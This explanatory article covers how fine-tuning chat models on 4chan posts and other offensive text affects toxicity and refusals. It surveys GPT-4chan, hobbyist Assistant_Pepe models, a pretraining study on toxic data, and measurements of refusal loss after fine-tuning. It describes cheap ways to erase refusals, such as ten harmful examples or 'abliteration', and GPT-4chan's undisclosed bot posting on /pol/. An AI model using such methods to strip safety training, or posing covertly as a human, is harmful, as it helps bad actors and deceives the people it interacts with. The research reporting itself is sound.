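# Fine-tuning chat models on fringe and offensive internet text: what happens to their safety behaviour

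## Chat models, further training and the kinds of dark text

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users in conversation and to decline some requests. Another person or company, here called the modifier, can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text they choose, such as medical notes, legal letters or computer code. They can also use dark text, which is fringe, hateful, vulgar or otherwise offensive writing from the internet, such as posts from the message board 4chan. How dark text affects a chat model's politeness and its refusal of harmful requests depends on the text and the form in which the modifier presents it. It also depends on which change is meant, since people use "loss of safety" for several different things.

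### How a chat model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained the largest of six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally unsuited to specific practical uses, so developers train them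 further in a phase called post-training.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to produce the replies in a large number of example conversations. Training on preferences usually follows, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) defines its two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model on people's judgements, then uses its scores to train the chat model. Direct preference optimization trains the chat model directly on the preference data, without a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, follows this order and adds a final round of reinforcement learning. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which copies most of the Olmo 3 procedure, uses 2.1 million example conversations followed by 150,000 pairs of a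 preferred and a rejected answer.

Safety training teaches a model what to refuse and how to behave. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), large numbers of workers at the big AI companies instruct the models when and how to decline. Safety training is often not a separate stage. In the Olmo 3 mixture, a safety set named CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million conversations, about half of one percent, alongside mathematics problems and everyday chat. The K2 Team's outline of its training sequence has a safety check at the end but no separate stage of safety training. Researchers who want to study refusals in isolation can use less data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes safety-training three base models of eight or nine billion parameters on 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 harmless ones.

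*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages of training with SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the model after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0%, and the final Instruct version to 3.9%. On another collection, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The whole drop came with supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and later stages reversed a small part of it. The checkpoints differ in both data and training method, so the figures do not show which examples caused the drop. A low rate of unsafe answers also does not prove that a model is refusing. The base model had not been taught to refuse, yet it gave no unsafe answer to most of the requests, presumably because its answers were often off topic.

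Fine-tuning by an outsider adjusts the same weights that safety training adjusted, and it comes later.

### Why people train on dark text

The most respectable reason to train a model on extremist text is to help with moderation. Extremist forums develop slang that outsiders cannot read, and developers usually filter toxic writing out of pretraining data, so general-purpose models may never learn it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) show that the chat model Llama 3.3 interpreted one forum's slang for suicide as "forming romantic relationships". They collected 19.4 million posts from a white supremacist forum and a misogynist one, then continued training a classifier, a language model that sorts text and does not converse, on about nine million posts from each. Its scores on two tests of detecting radical content rose by 3.6% and 5.2%, and it improved even when the posts came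 from an ideology unrelated to the test. An earlier paper, *Spread Love Not Hate* (Gokhale, Kane and colleagues, 2022), casts doubt on whether the training text needs to be hateful. It trained versions of the classifier BERT on hateful, non-hateful and mixed tweets, and the non-hateful tweets produced hate detectors that were as good or better. Learning how people write on a platform may therefore matter more than learning from their hateful posts in particular.

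Researchers have also used generative models to help train hate speech detectors. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) describes training GPT-2, an early base model, on labelled hate speech, then adding the hate speech it generated to a classifier's training set. About two thirds of GPT-2's output was discarded because it was not hateful enough.

Social scientists can also use such models in place of survey respondents. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) describes how to fine-tune a model on the views of an online community and then give the model a survey. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told the reporters of the Michigan Public piece that police might want a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack.

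Fiction writers complain that chat models play villains poorly, and some evidence supports this. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated how faithfully they played each one. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but decent characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, which is a reasonable inference, but they only compared finished chat models with one another.

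Other people modify models to entertain or provoke. The best-known example is GPT-4chan, a model trained on 4chan posts in 2022. Others simply dislike refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Michigan Public that he objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. People with this complaint do not particularly need offensive text to modify a model, and many use none.

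### What the training loss rewards

In training, a program runs through a text and compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next. The measure of error is the loss, which in its standard form is

L = −Σ log p(next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed, and the sum runs over all the tokens that count. Training changes the weights so as to make L smaller.

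Suppose the text so far is "That is a", and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 and "daft" a probability of 0.002. If the next token in the training text is "good", it adds −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats, to the loss (nats are the units for natural logarithms). If the next token is "daft", it adds 6.2 nats, nine times as much.

A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss pushes up the score of the actual next token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.5 for "good" and 0.998 for "daft", so "daft" has nine times the loss but only about twice the push. A token with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02, about a fiftieth of what "daft" gets, which is why a model can train on a lot of familiar prose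 and barely change.

The effect of training on an unlikely token also depends on how strongly the model predicted something else. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens to which a model gave a low probability while strongly favouring a different continuation. Fitting such a token takes large changes to the weights, which can overwrite what the model had learned. When the researchers left the most extreme of these tokens out of the loss, the usual decline in general ability nearly vanished. An insult in answer to a polite question is plausibly such a token, since a chat model gives a high probability to a civil reply.

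Common words and stock phrases vastly outnumber rare words, so their combined effect on training can be larger. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy tokens can together use up most of the training signal. For example, a hundred tokens at probability 0.95 have pushes that add up to 5, compared with 0.998 for one "daft". An unlikely token still moves a model more than a likely one does, but the effect of a whole dataset depends on its mixture of the two.

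The formula has no term for offensiveness, either. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct on inoffensive text, correct answers to programming exercises. Its results on other tasks fell by about 35% on average. When they left out the tokens to which the model had assigned a probability below roughly 0.4, between a fifth and a quarter of the total, the drop shrank to 0.16%. The reference answers were not what the model would have written. Dark text is unlikely text for a polite chat model, but so is much other text, so an experiment meant to show that dark content causes the damage needs a control run with the same further training on ordinary text.

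### Raw posts, question-and-answer pairs and adapters

Someone modifying a model can train it on a forum in two ways. Continued pretraining uses the raw posts, with no questions or answers marked, and every token counts toward the loss. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs uses a conversation format, and only the tokens in the reply count. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses this rule by multiplying each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token is in the reply and by 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to produce the assistant's response, not to predict the user's question. These weights are a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats them as one choice among many and proposes giving the prompt some weight too.

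Suppose someone in a thread asks why a bicycle chain keeps slipping, and someone else replies that a muppet who never cleans a chain should expect it. A model trained on the raw thread learns to write both the question and the jeer, and nothing marks either as the assistant's own voice. If the exchange is instead formatted as a user message and an assistant reply, the model learns that the assistant calls users muppets when they ask about bicycles. Training on the pair would probably change the model's manner toward users more directly. Only experiments can show how much training on raw posts affects the model's conversations.

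Some datasets fall between the two. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) describes pairing a community's tweets, used word for word as replies, with randomly chosen instructions, which puts raw posts into a conversational format. The text in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* is further from the source because a stronger model reads the community's posts and writes both the questions and the answers. Two studies that both report training on "forum text" may therefore have used rather different data.

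The modifier also chooses how much of the model to change. Full training adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the new table is W₀ + AB, where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes are simple enough for such a product to capture (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that they are not always so simple. On programming and mathematics, full training made changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank than LoRA, where rank is the width an adapter would need to reproduce them.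 In the usual settings, LoRA learned the new subject less well but kept more of the old abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgets less, "but not always". That qualification is fair, since Wu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, including for the model that lost 35%.

### Five kinds of dark text

"Toxic data" and "4chan data" are loose labels. The experiments on chat models use at least five kinds of text. The examples below are invented.

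| Kind | Example | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar but accurate | "Your damn yeast is dead. The water was too hot, so buy another packet." | Rude wording, sound content |
| Hateful forum talk | "Everyone from the east bank of the river is a thief and you all know it." | Contempt for a group |
| Popular low-grade posts | "Nobody is ready for what this kitchen trick does!! Share before it's gone" | Thin content made to attract attention |
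| Wrong or reckless advice | "If the smoke alarm keeps going off, take the battery out and leave it out." | Civil wording, dangerous content |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | A user wants a note that will frighten a former flatmate into paying a debt, and the reply provides it. | The assistant does what safety training taught it to decline |

A finding about one of these kinds is weak evidence about the others, because the training examples reward different behaviour. The yeast answer would fail any filter for bad language, but its baking advice works, so a model trained on a thousand answers like it gets practice in swearing. The smoke alarm answer would pass the same filter, but following it could kill a family. Training on a thousand of those gives a model practice in giving bad advice in a helpful tone, which seems more worrying. Only the compliant answers respond to requests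 that a chat model would refuse, so they directly contradict safety training. Hateful talk and low-grade posts need not contain a request.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues had a language model write a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to each of many harmless questions, on subjects such as medicine. They fine-tuned chat models on the incorrect answers and used the correct ones as the baseline. Every model they tested went on to give harmful answers to open-ended questions on other subjects. This is good evidence about wrong advice in question-and-answer form, but it leaves open what training on a forum's insults would do, especially if they were kept as raw posts.

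A comparison between kinds of dark text is often also a comparison between formats, because forum talk tends to reach a model as raw text, while advice and compliant answers tend to reach it as prompt-and-response pairs. Real collections also mix the kinds. A scrape of one message board may contain slurs, correct computer repair tips full of swearing, and bad medical advice, and a single result for the whole scrape doesn't show which of them was responsible.

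### Four kinds of change

Researchers who retrain a chat model on dark text look for four changes, each with its own measure. The first is fewer refusals, usually measured by the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out. The second is toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening language in the model's output, whatever the user asked. The third is broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on questions unrelated to the training text. This is called emergent misalignment when it follows training on a narrow kind of bad answer. The fourth is lost ability, which shows up as lower scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

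A model's tone and its refusals can change separately. A model that has picked up the yeast answer's manner may swear at a user and still refuse to help with a threat. Other models lose their refusals but stay cheerful, and their replies would get a low toxicity score. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher interviewed by Michigan Public, was struck by the "bubbly persona" of some models like this, which called a plan to build a bomb a great idea.

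Lost ability is the least alarming of the four, but it easily distorts measurements of the other three. It can happen without any dark text. Diao and colleagues found that three chat models of 4 to 32 billion parameters dropped between 3.2 and 6.0 points on general tests after ordinary fine-tuning on 19,000 mathematics problems. A model that is damaged badly enough gives muddled answers to all requests, including harmful ones. A judge model that looks for refusals will then count fewer of them, while one that looks for usable harmful content may rate the model as safer.

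## Models trained on 4chan and the claim that the data improved them

Hobbyists made the best-known models trained on 4chan. Some of these models scored higher on benchmarks than the ones they started from, and some people credit the 4chan posts for this. Most of the 4chan models are of little use for studying how such posts affect safety training, because they started from models that already didn't refuse requests.

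### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter base model from the research group EleutherAI. The Next Web reported that Kilcher trained it on more than 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and incorporated the board's thread structure. According to the model card (the page that describes a published model), ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the training made one pass through the data. The card also says the model could be used in moderation, because text that is much more probable under GPT-4chan than under GPT-J may well be toxic.

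Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling its users. According to a forum post that quotes Vice's report, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'*, nine copies of the bot posted around 15,000 times in 24 hours, which Kilcher put at more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and quickly drew objections. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the site, KCramer wrote that there had been over 30,000 posts and held Kilcher responsible for their content. KCramer had also tried the demo four times, starting from harmless tweets, and got offensive text three times. In one case the model turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A doctor and safety researcher in the same discussion objected that Kilcher had experimented on people, many of them teenagers,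 without their knowledge or consent, and said no ethics board would allow this. The doctor wanted researchers to have to apply for access to the model, as they do for some medical datasets.

Kilcher challenged critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-J, or a list of swear words, did not. In a news report excerpted by the AI Incident Database, he said "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt", since the bot only wrote in the board's usual style. The challenge is a fair response to people who wanted the weights withheld, but it doesn't answer the complaint about posting in secret. It also fits poorly with Kilcher's praise for the model, which he said "perfectly encapsulated" the board's mix of trolling and distrust. If fine-tuning produced a much better imitation than GPT-J could, it also made it easier to flood a forum with such posts. One commenter similarly said the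 main risk was automated posting in bulk.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model available, with warnings and the online demo switched off, because he thought researchers could learn from it. After more complaints, the company quickly released a feature that restricts who can download a model, and soon afterwards, according to The Gradient, it disabled access altogether. By then more than 1,000 users had downloaded the model, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive. In a later discussion, *Conditions for availability*, some people still argued for restoring access to users who stated their research plans.

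GPT-4chan was plainly toxic, but it gives almost no evidence about the loss of safety training, because GPT-J, the base model it was fine-tuned from, had none. One pass through raw 4chan posts taught GPT-J to write like the forum's users.

### Later models and their starting points

Other hobbyists have since repeated the idea with newer models. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, both built on base models. The training posts date mostly from 2023 and exclude /pol/, so these models learned from different boards than Kilcher's did. v2ray chose 4chan because it contains "coherent replies and nice topics" and because talking to an imitation of it is fun. The model card for the smaller one, *GPT4chan-8B*, limits it to research and makes users responsible for any bad output. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a reworking of GPT-4chan built on Qwen 2.5, is available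 only to researchers and safety teams its makers can verify.

The Assistant_Pepe models of 2026 are different because they are meant to be useful as well as rude. Their developer, who goes by SicariusSicariiStuff, set out to maximize "helpfulness + shitposting" and reduce positivity. The first was the 8-billion-parameter model. The hosting company Featherless lists its starting model in *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026) as a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron UltraLong chat model with "Abliterated" in the name, a hobbyist term for a model whose refusals someone has removed. Featherless rates Assistant_Pepe 8B at 8.8 on a scale where 10 means completely uncensored, and rates the starting model at 7.2 in *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated* (2026). By these ratings, the model was already largely uncensored before the Assistant_Pepe training began.

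The 70B model followed in March and the 32B in May, according to the dates on Featherless. The model card for SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026) lists the starting model as Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, and the developer complains at length about how hard it was to remove the "assistant slop". The card for SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) lists "Llama 3.1 70B base". Here "base" may only mean the model that the developer started from, because the same card also uses the word for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is a chat model.

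| Model | Starting model | Safety training at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 6B | GPT-J | None (base model) |
| GPT4chan, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | None (base model) |
| GPT4chan, 24B | Mistral Small 24B Base | None (base model) |
| Assistant_Pepe, 8B | Nemotron UltraLong, edited | Refusals already removed |
| Assistant_Pepe, 32B | Qwen3-32B | Chat model |
| Assistant_Pepe, 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Unclear from the card |

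Only the 32B model clearly started as an ordinary chat model, so it is the one whose refusals the new training could have weakened. Its developer rates it 7.5 out of 10 for lack of censorship, against 9.5 for the 70B. The card gives no rating for the original Qwen3-32B, so the 7.5 does not show how much changed. The score is also the developer's own rating, not a harmful compliance rate on a fixed set of requests.

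### The argument that 4chan data helps

According to the 70B model's card, its results "substantially strengthen" earlier speculation about 4chan data. The argument combines these results with the older claim about GPT-4chan, roughly as follows.

1. GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully.
2. Assistant_Pepe scored higher than comparable models on the UGI leaderboard.
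3. Higher scores on these tests mean a better model.
4. The 4chan text caused the higher scores.

The scores are largely undisputed, but there are problems with what earns a high score on the tests and with attributing the scores to the data.

#### What TruthfulQA rewards

Kilcher called GPT-4chan "more truthful" than any other GPT, based on its score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. This benchmark consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, and the model has to give the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. For example, if the question is how long a goldfish remembers things, a model trained on a lot of web text will probably choose "three seconds" because that answer appears there so often. A model that has learned nothing about goldfish will sometimes pick the true answer by luck. Learning more from web text can therefore lower the score,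 and in the benchmark's early results the larger versions of GPT-3 did worse than the smaller ones.

GPT-4chan scored 0.225 on the benchmark. One of the benchmark's authors pointed out at the time that random guessing scores 0.226 and that a recent Anthropic model had reached 0.31. Since GPT-4chan beat GPT-J, GPT-J must have scored below chance, and the fine-tuning raised the score only to about the level of guessing.

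A model can make that improvement by losing its preference for popular myths, without learning which answers are true. Training on /pol/ posts might well have this effect, given what Kilcher described as their "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". That explanation is a guess, but the score is no reason to think instead that the model learned something. The benchmark's author also recommended testing models on answers they write themselves, where distrust alone would presumably help less. Delangue, more cautious than Kilcher, said the result gave insight into the limitations of existing benchmarks.

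#### What UGI rewards

The overall score on the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard measures how much a model knows about controversial subjects and how willing it is to tell the user. In April 2026, Assistant_Pepe 70B ranked first among models of its size and in the top ten of all models tested.

How often a model refuses to answer can greatly change such a score. Imagine two models that could each answer 70% of the questions correctly. One refuses half of the questions at random and scores 35%. The other answers everything and scores 70%. Removing the first model's refusals would double its score without teaching it anything. An assistant trained to be blunt therefore has an advantage on this test even if the training made it no more capable.

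In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, Animus777 asked the leaderboard's maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, whether a model near the top was smarter than the others or just less censored. The maintainer replied that nearly all the questions were about being uncensored, which made it hard to rank intelligence separately. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer added that even the knowledge questions covered topics that a model has to be willing to discuss. A participant in that discussion inferred from the rounding that the willingness score rested on only 11 questions, so that a single answer separated a 9.1 from a 10.

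These exchanges concern an older version of the test. The maintainer planned to add separate questions that contained nothing for a model to refuse, and the leaderboard now has an intelligence score called NatInt. Assistant_Pepe 70B scored 35.25 on it, compared with 30.87 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 31.37 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. If NatInt follows the maintainer's plan, refusals cannot explain much of that difference. This gain of about four points is the strongest numerical evidence for the claim, though the card gives no margin of error.

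#### Whether the 4chan text was the cause

Even if the gain is real, the 4chan posts are only one possible cause. Neither the 32B nor the 70B model card reports a control run.

According to AI-Radar, the 8B model beat NVIDIA's Nemotron, and its "political alignment" shifted as well. But the developer started from a Nemotron with its refusals removed, so the two models differ by that edit as well as by the later training. Featherless describes the edited Nemotron as reportedly a little more capable than the original, before any Assistant_Pepe training. *Impish_LLAMA_4B_Abliterated*, by the same developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, reports that removing another model's refusals raised its intelligence as measured by UGI and changed its measured political ideology. That edit involved no 4chan posts. Removing refusals could therefore explain both effects that AI-Radar's account links to the 4chan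 data. A fair test would compare Assistant_Pepe 8B with the edited Nemotron.

Selection may also have helped the 70B model. The developer trained several competing variations, some better at coding and others more entertaining, and chose one described in its model card as showing "lateral thinking". The best of several attempts will usually look better than the typical one, even if the data had no effect.

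The evidence for lateral thinking is two trick questions, one of which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away when the purpose is to wash the car. The model answered both correctly on the first try, and the developer stresses that the training data contained no such answers. Still, two questions are a very small test. According to the card, a 32B variant trained on the same data never got both right, which would mean the 4chan text alone was not enough to produce the ability. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the card describes the 32B variant as built on Qwen 2.5, while the model the developer released in May lists Qwen3.

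### Adding 4chan text during pretraining

A better test would train several models that differ only in the amount of 4chan text in their training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, though they studied pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the design of Olmo-1B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the same published archive of /pol/ posts that Kilcher had used. They kept the amount of clean text fixed, raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

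Their hypothesis was that a model which has seen very little toxic text has no clear internal concept of toxicity. Researchers often treat a concept inside a model as a direction in the space of its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

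E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that a concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, a concept for informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from sounding informal. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

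The results from the language models were consistent with the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from a model's activations. On average, the classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, though only by about one percentage point. The model trained with 4chan text also had more components that were especially good at detecting toxicity.

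They then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text, without changing its weights. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

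| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering, but at every steering strength it was less toxic than the clean model, which had seen no 4chan text. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share it rose again, but stayed below the clean model's.

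The lowest toxicity scores came with a higher loss, 3.23 instead of 2.62, which means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by almost half. The advantage is smaller in a fairer comparison, between models with similar losses. Under medium steering, the 10% model has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. It is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The result for weak steering is more convincing, because the 10% model is then less toxic on both collections than the clean model under medium steering, and also has a lower loss.

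Ordinary post-training gave mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model and the clean model had similar ToxiGen scores, 37.62 and 39.27. After direct preference optimization, the gap was much larger, 27.45 against 38.86. Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that produce harmful output. Without steering, it succeeded 82% of the time on the 10% model and 80% on the clean one. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance with 200 prompts.

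The study also touches on the hobbyists' claim that 4chan text makes models cleverer. Adding a moderate amount of it raised scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But Li and colleagues added the posts to a fixed amount of clean text, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. To attribute the higher scores to the posts, they would have needed to compare these models with one trained on the same amount of extra clean text.

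Li and colleagues say they give a "definitive answer" on whether developers should filter toxic text out of pretraining. That claim seems too strong for a study of one forum, one small model size and two seeds. Elsewhere they are more careful and advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment. Still, the study makes a good case that removing all toxic text can make a model's toxicity harder to control later.

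### From pretraining to a finished chat model

These results don't justify fine-tuning a finished chat model on 4chan, mainly because the order of training is different. In the study, the model was trained on the toxic text first, and steering or preference training then suppressed what it had learned. Fine-tuning a chat model puts the toxic text last, with nothing afterwards to suppress its effects. The closest figures in the study are for the models without steering, where the 4chan text raised toxicity by 8 points on one collection and 15 on the other.

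The supposed benefit may not apply to a model that has finished pretraining either. Li and colleagues compared models that had seen some toxic text with models that had seen almost none, while the models were still forming their concepts during pretraining. Current chat models have usually been pretrained on far more text than C4, and on more varied text. If a model can already recognise an insult well enough to decline to write one, it has less to gain from more examples, and fine-tuning on them will train it to write insults.

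Kilcher's fine-tuning data came entirely from /pol/, while the best model in the study was trained on a mix of 10% 4chan text and 90% clean text. The benefit began to shrink at higher shares of 4chan text.

Finally, the study measured toxicity, and its models had not been trained to refuse requests when the 4chan text was added. Its results therefore cannot show whether a model already trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse them after training on the same posts. A modifier could come closer to what Li and colleagues did by continuing pretraining on raw posts and then repeating the safety training. The preference-training result suggests that this might be worth testing, but none of the hobbyists' model cards describes such a step.

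## Loss of refusal

A refusal is a reply in which a chat model declines a request that its safety training taught it to treat as harmful. To test whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals, researchers send the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the share it carries out each time.

The harmful compliance rate counts only the harmful requests that a model carries out, so it can be lower than the share of requests the model doesn't refuse. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, answers 20 with a lecture or a safe alternative, carries out 30 and produces gibberish for the other 10. Its harmful compliance rate is 30%, but counting everything except refusals as harmful would give 60%.

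### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the best-known demonstration that fine-tuning weakens refusals. They tested two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after fine-tuning. The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful score.

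| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Each harmful example paired a harmful request with a compliant answer, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them cost less than $0.20. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, also weakened refusals. After this training, both models were consistently worse at declining requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than at declining other requests.

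Both models are long out of date, and none of the training data came from forum posts. Still, the result for ordinary instructions is a good reason to require a control run in any test of fringe or offensive text.

### Newer models

The largest recent set of measurements is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, five of them released in 2025. All the training data was harmless. Three datasets contained general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and a programming collection), and the other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. A judge model labelled the answers to 288 harmful requests, and a second judge model agreed with it 98% of the time on whether an answer complied.

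The table covers the 120 versions trained with LoRA. Each range shows the lowest and highest harmful compliance rates among that model's versions.

| Model | Before | After general instructions | After mathematics or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
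| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions raised harmful compliance in every run. Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions left it almost unchanged, except that mathematics problems raised OLMo 2's rate from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%. A plausible explanation is that collections like Alpaca train a model to start helping at once with requests of every sort, while mathematics problems look nothing like requests for help with a robbery, though this does not account for the OLMo 2 result.

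Full training on the general instructions weakened refusal more than LoRA did. It took Llama 3.1 8B to between 54% and 84%, and Qwen3 8B to between 41% and 71%. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points, and in one case by 26, so comparing dark text with ordinary text requires several runs of each.

Other recent papers also report weaker safety behaviour after fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated a version of the ten-example test on newer models, and Gemma 2 2B then refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, became substantially more harmful after training on Dolly.

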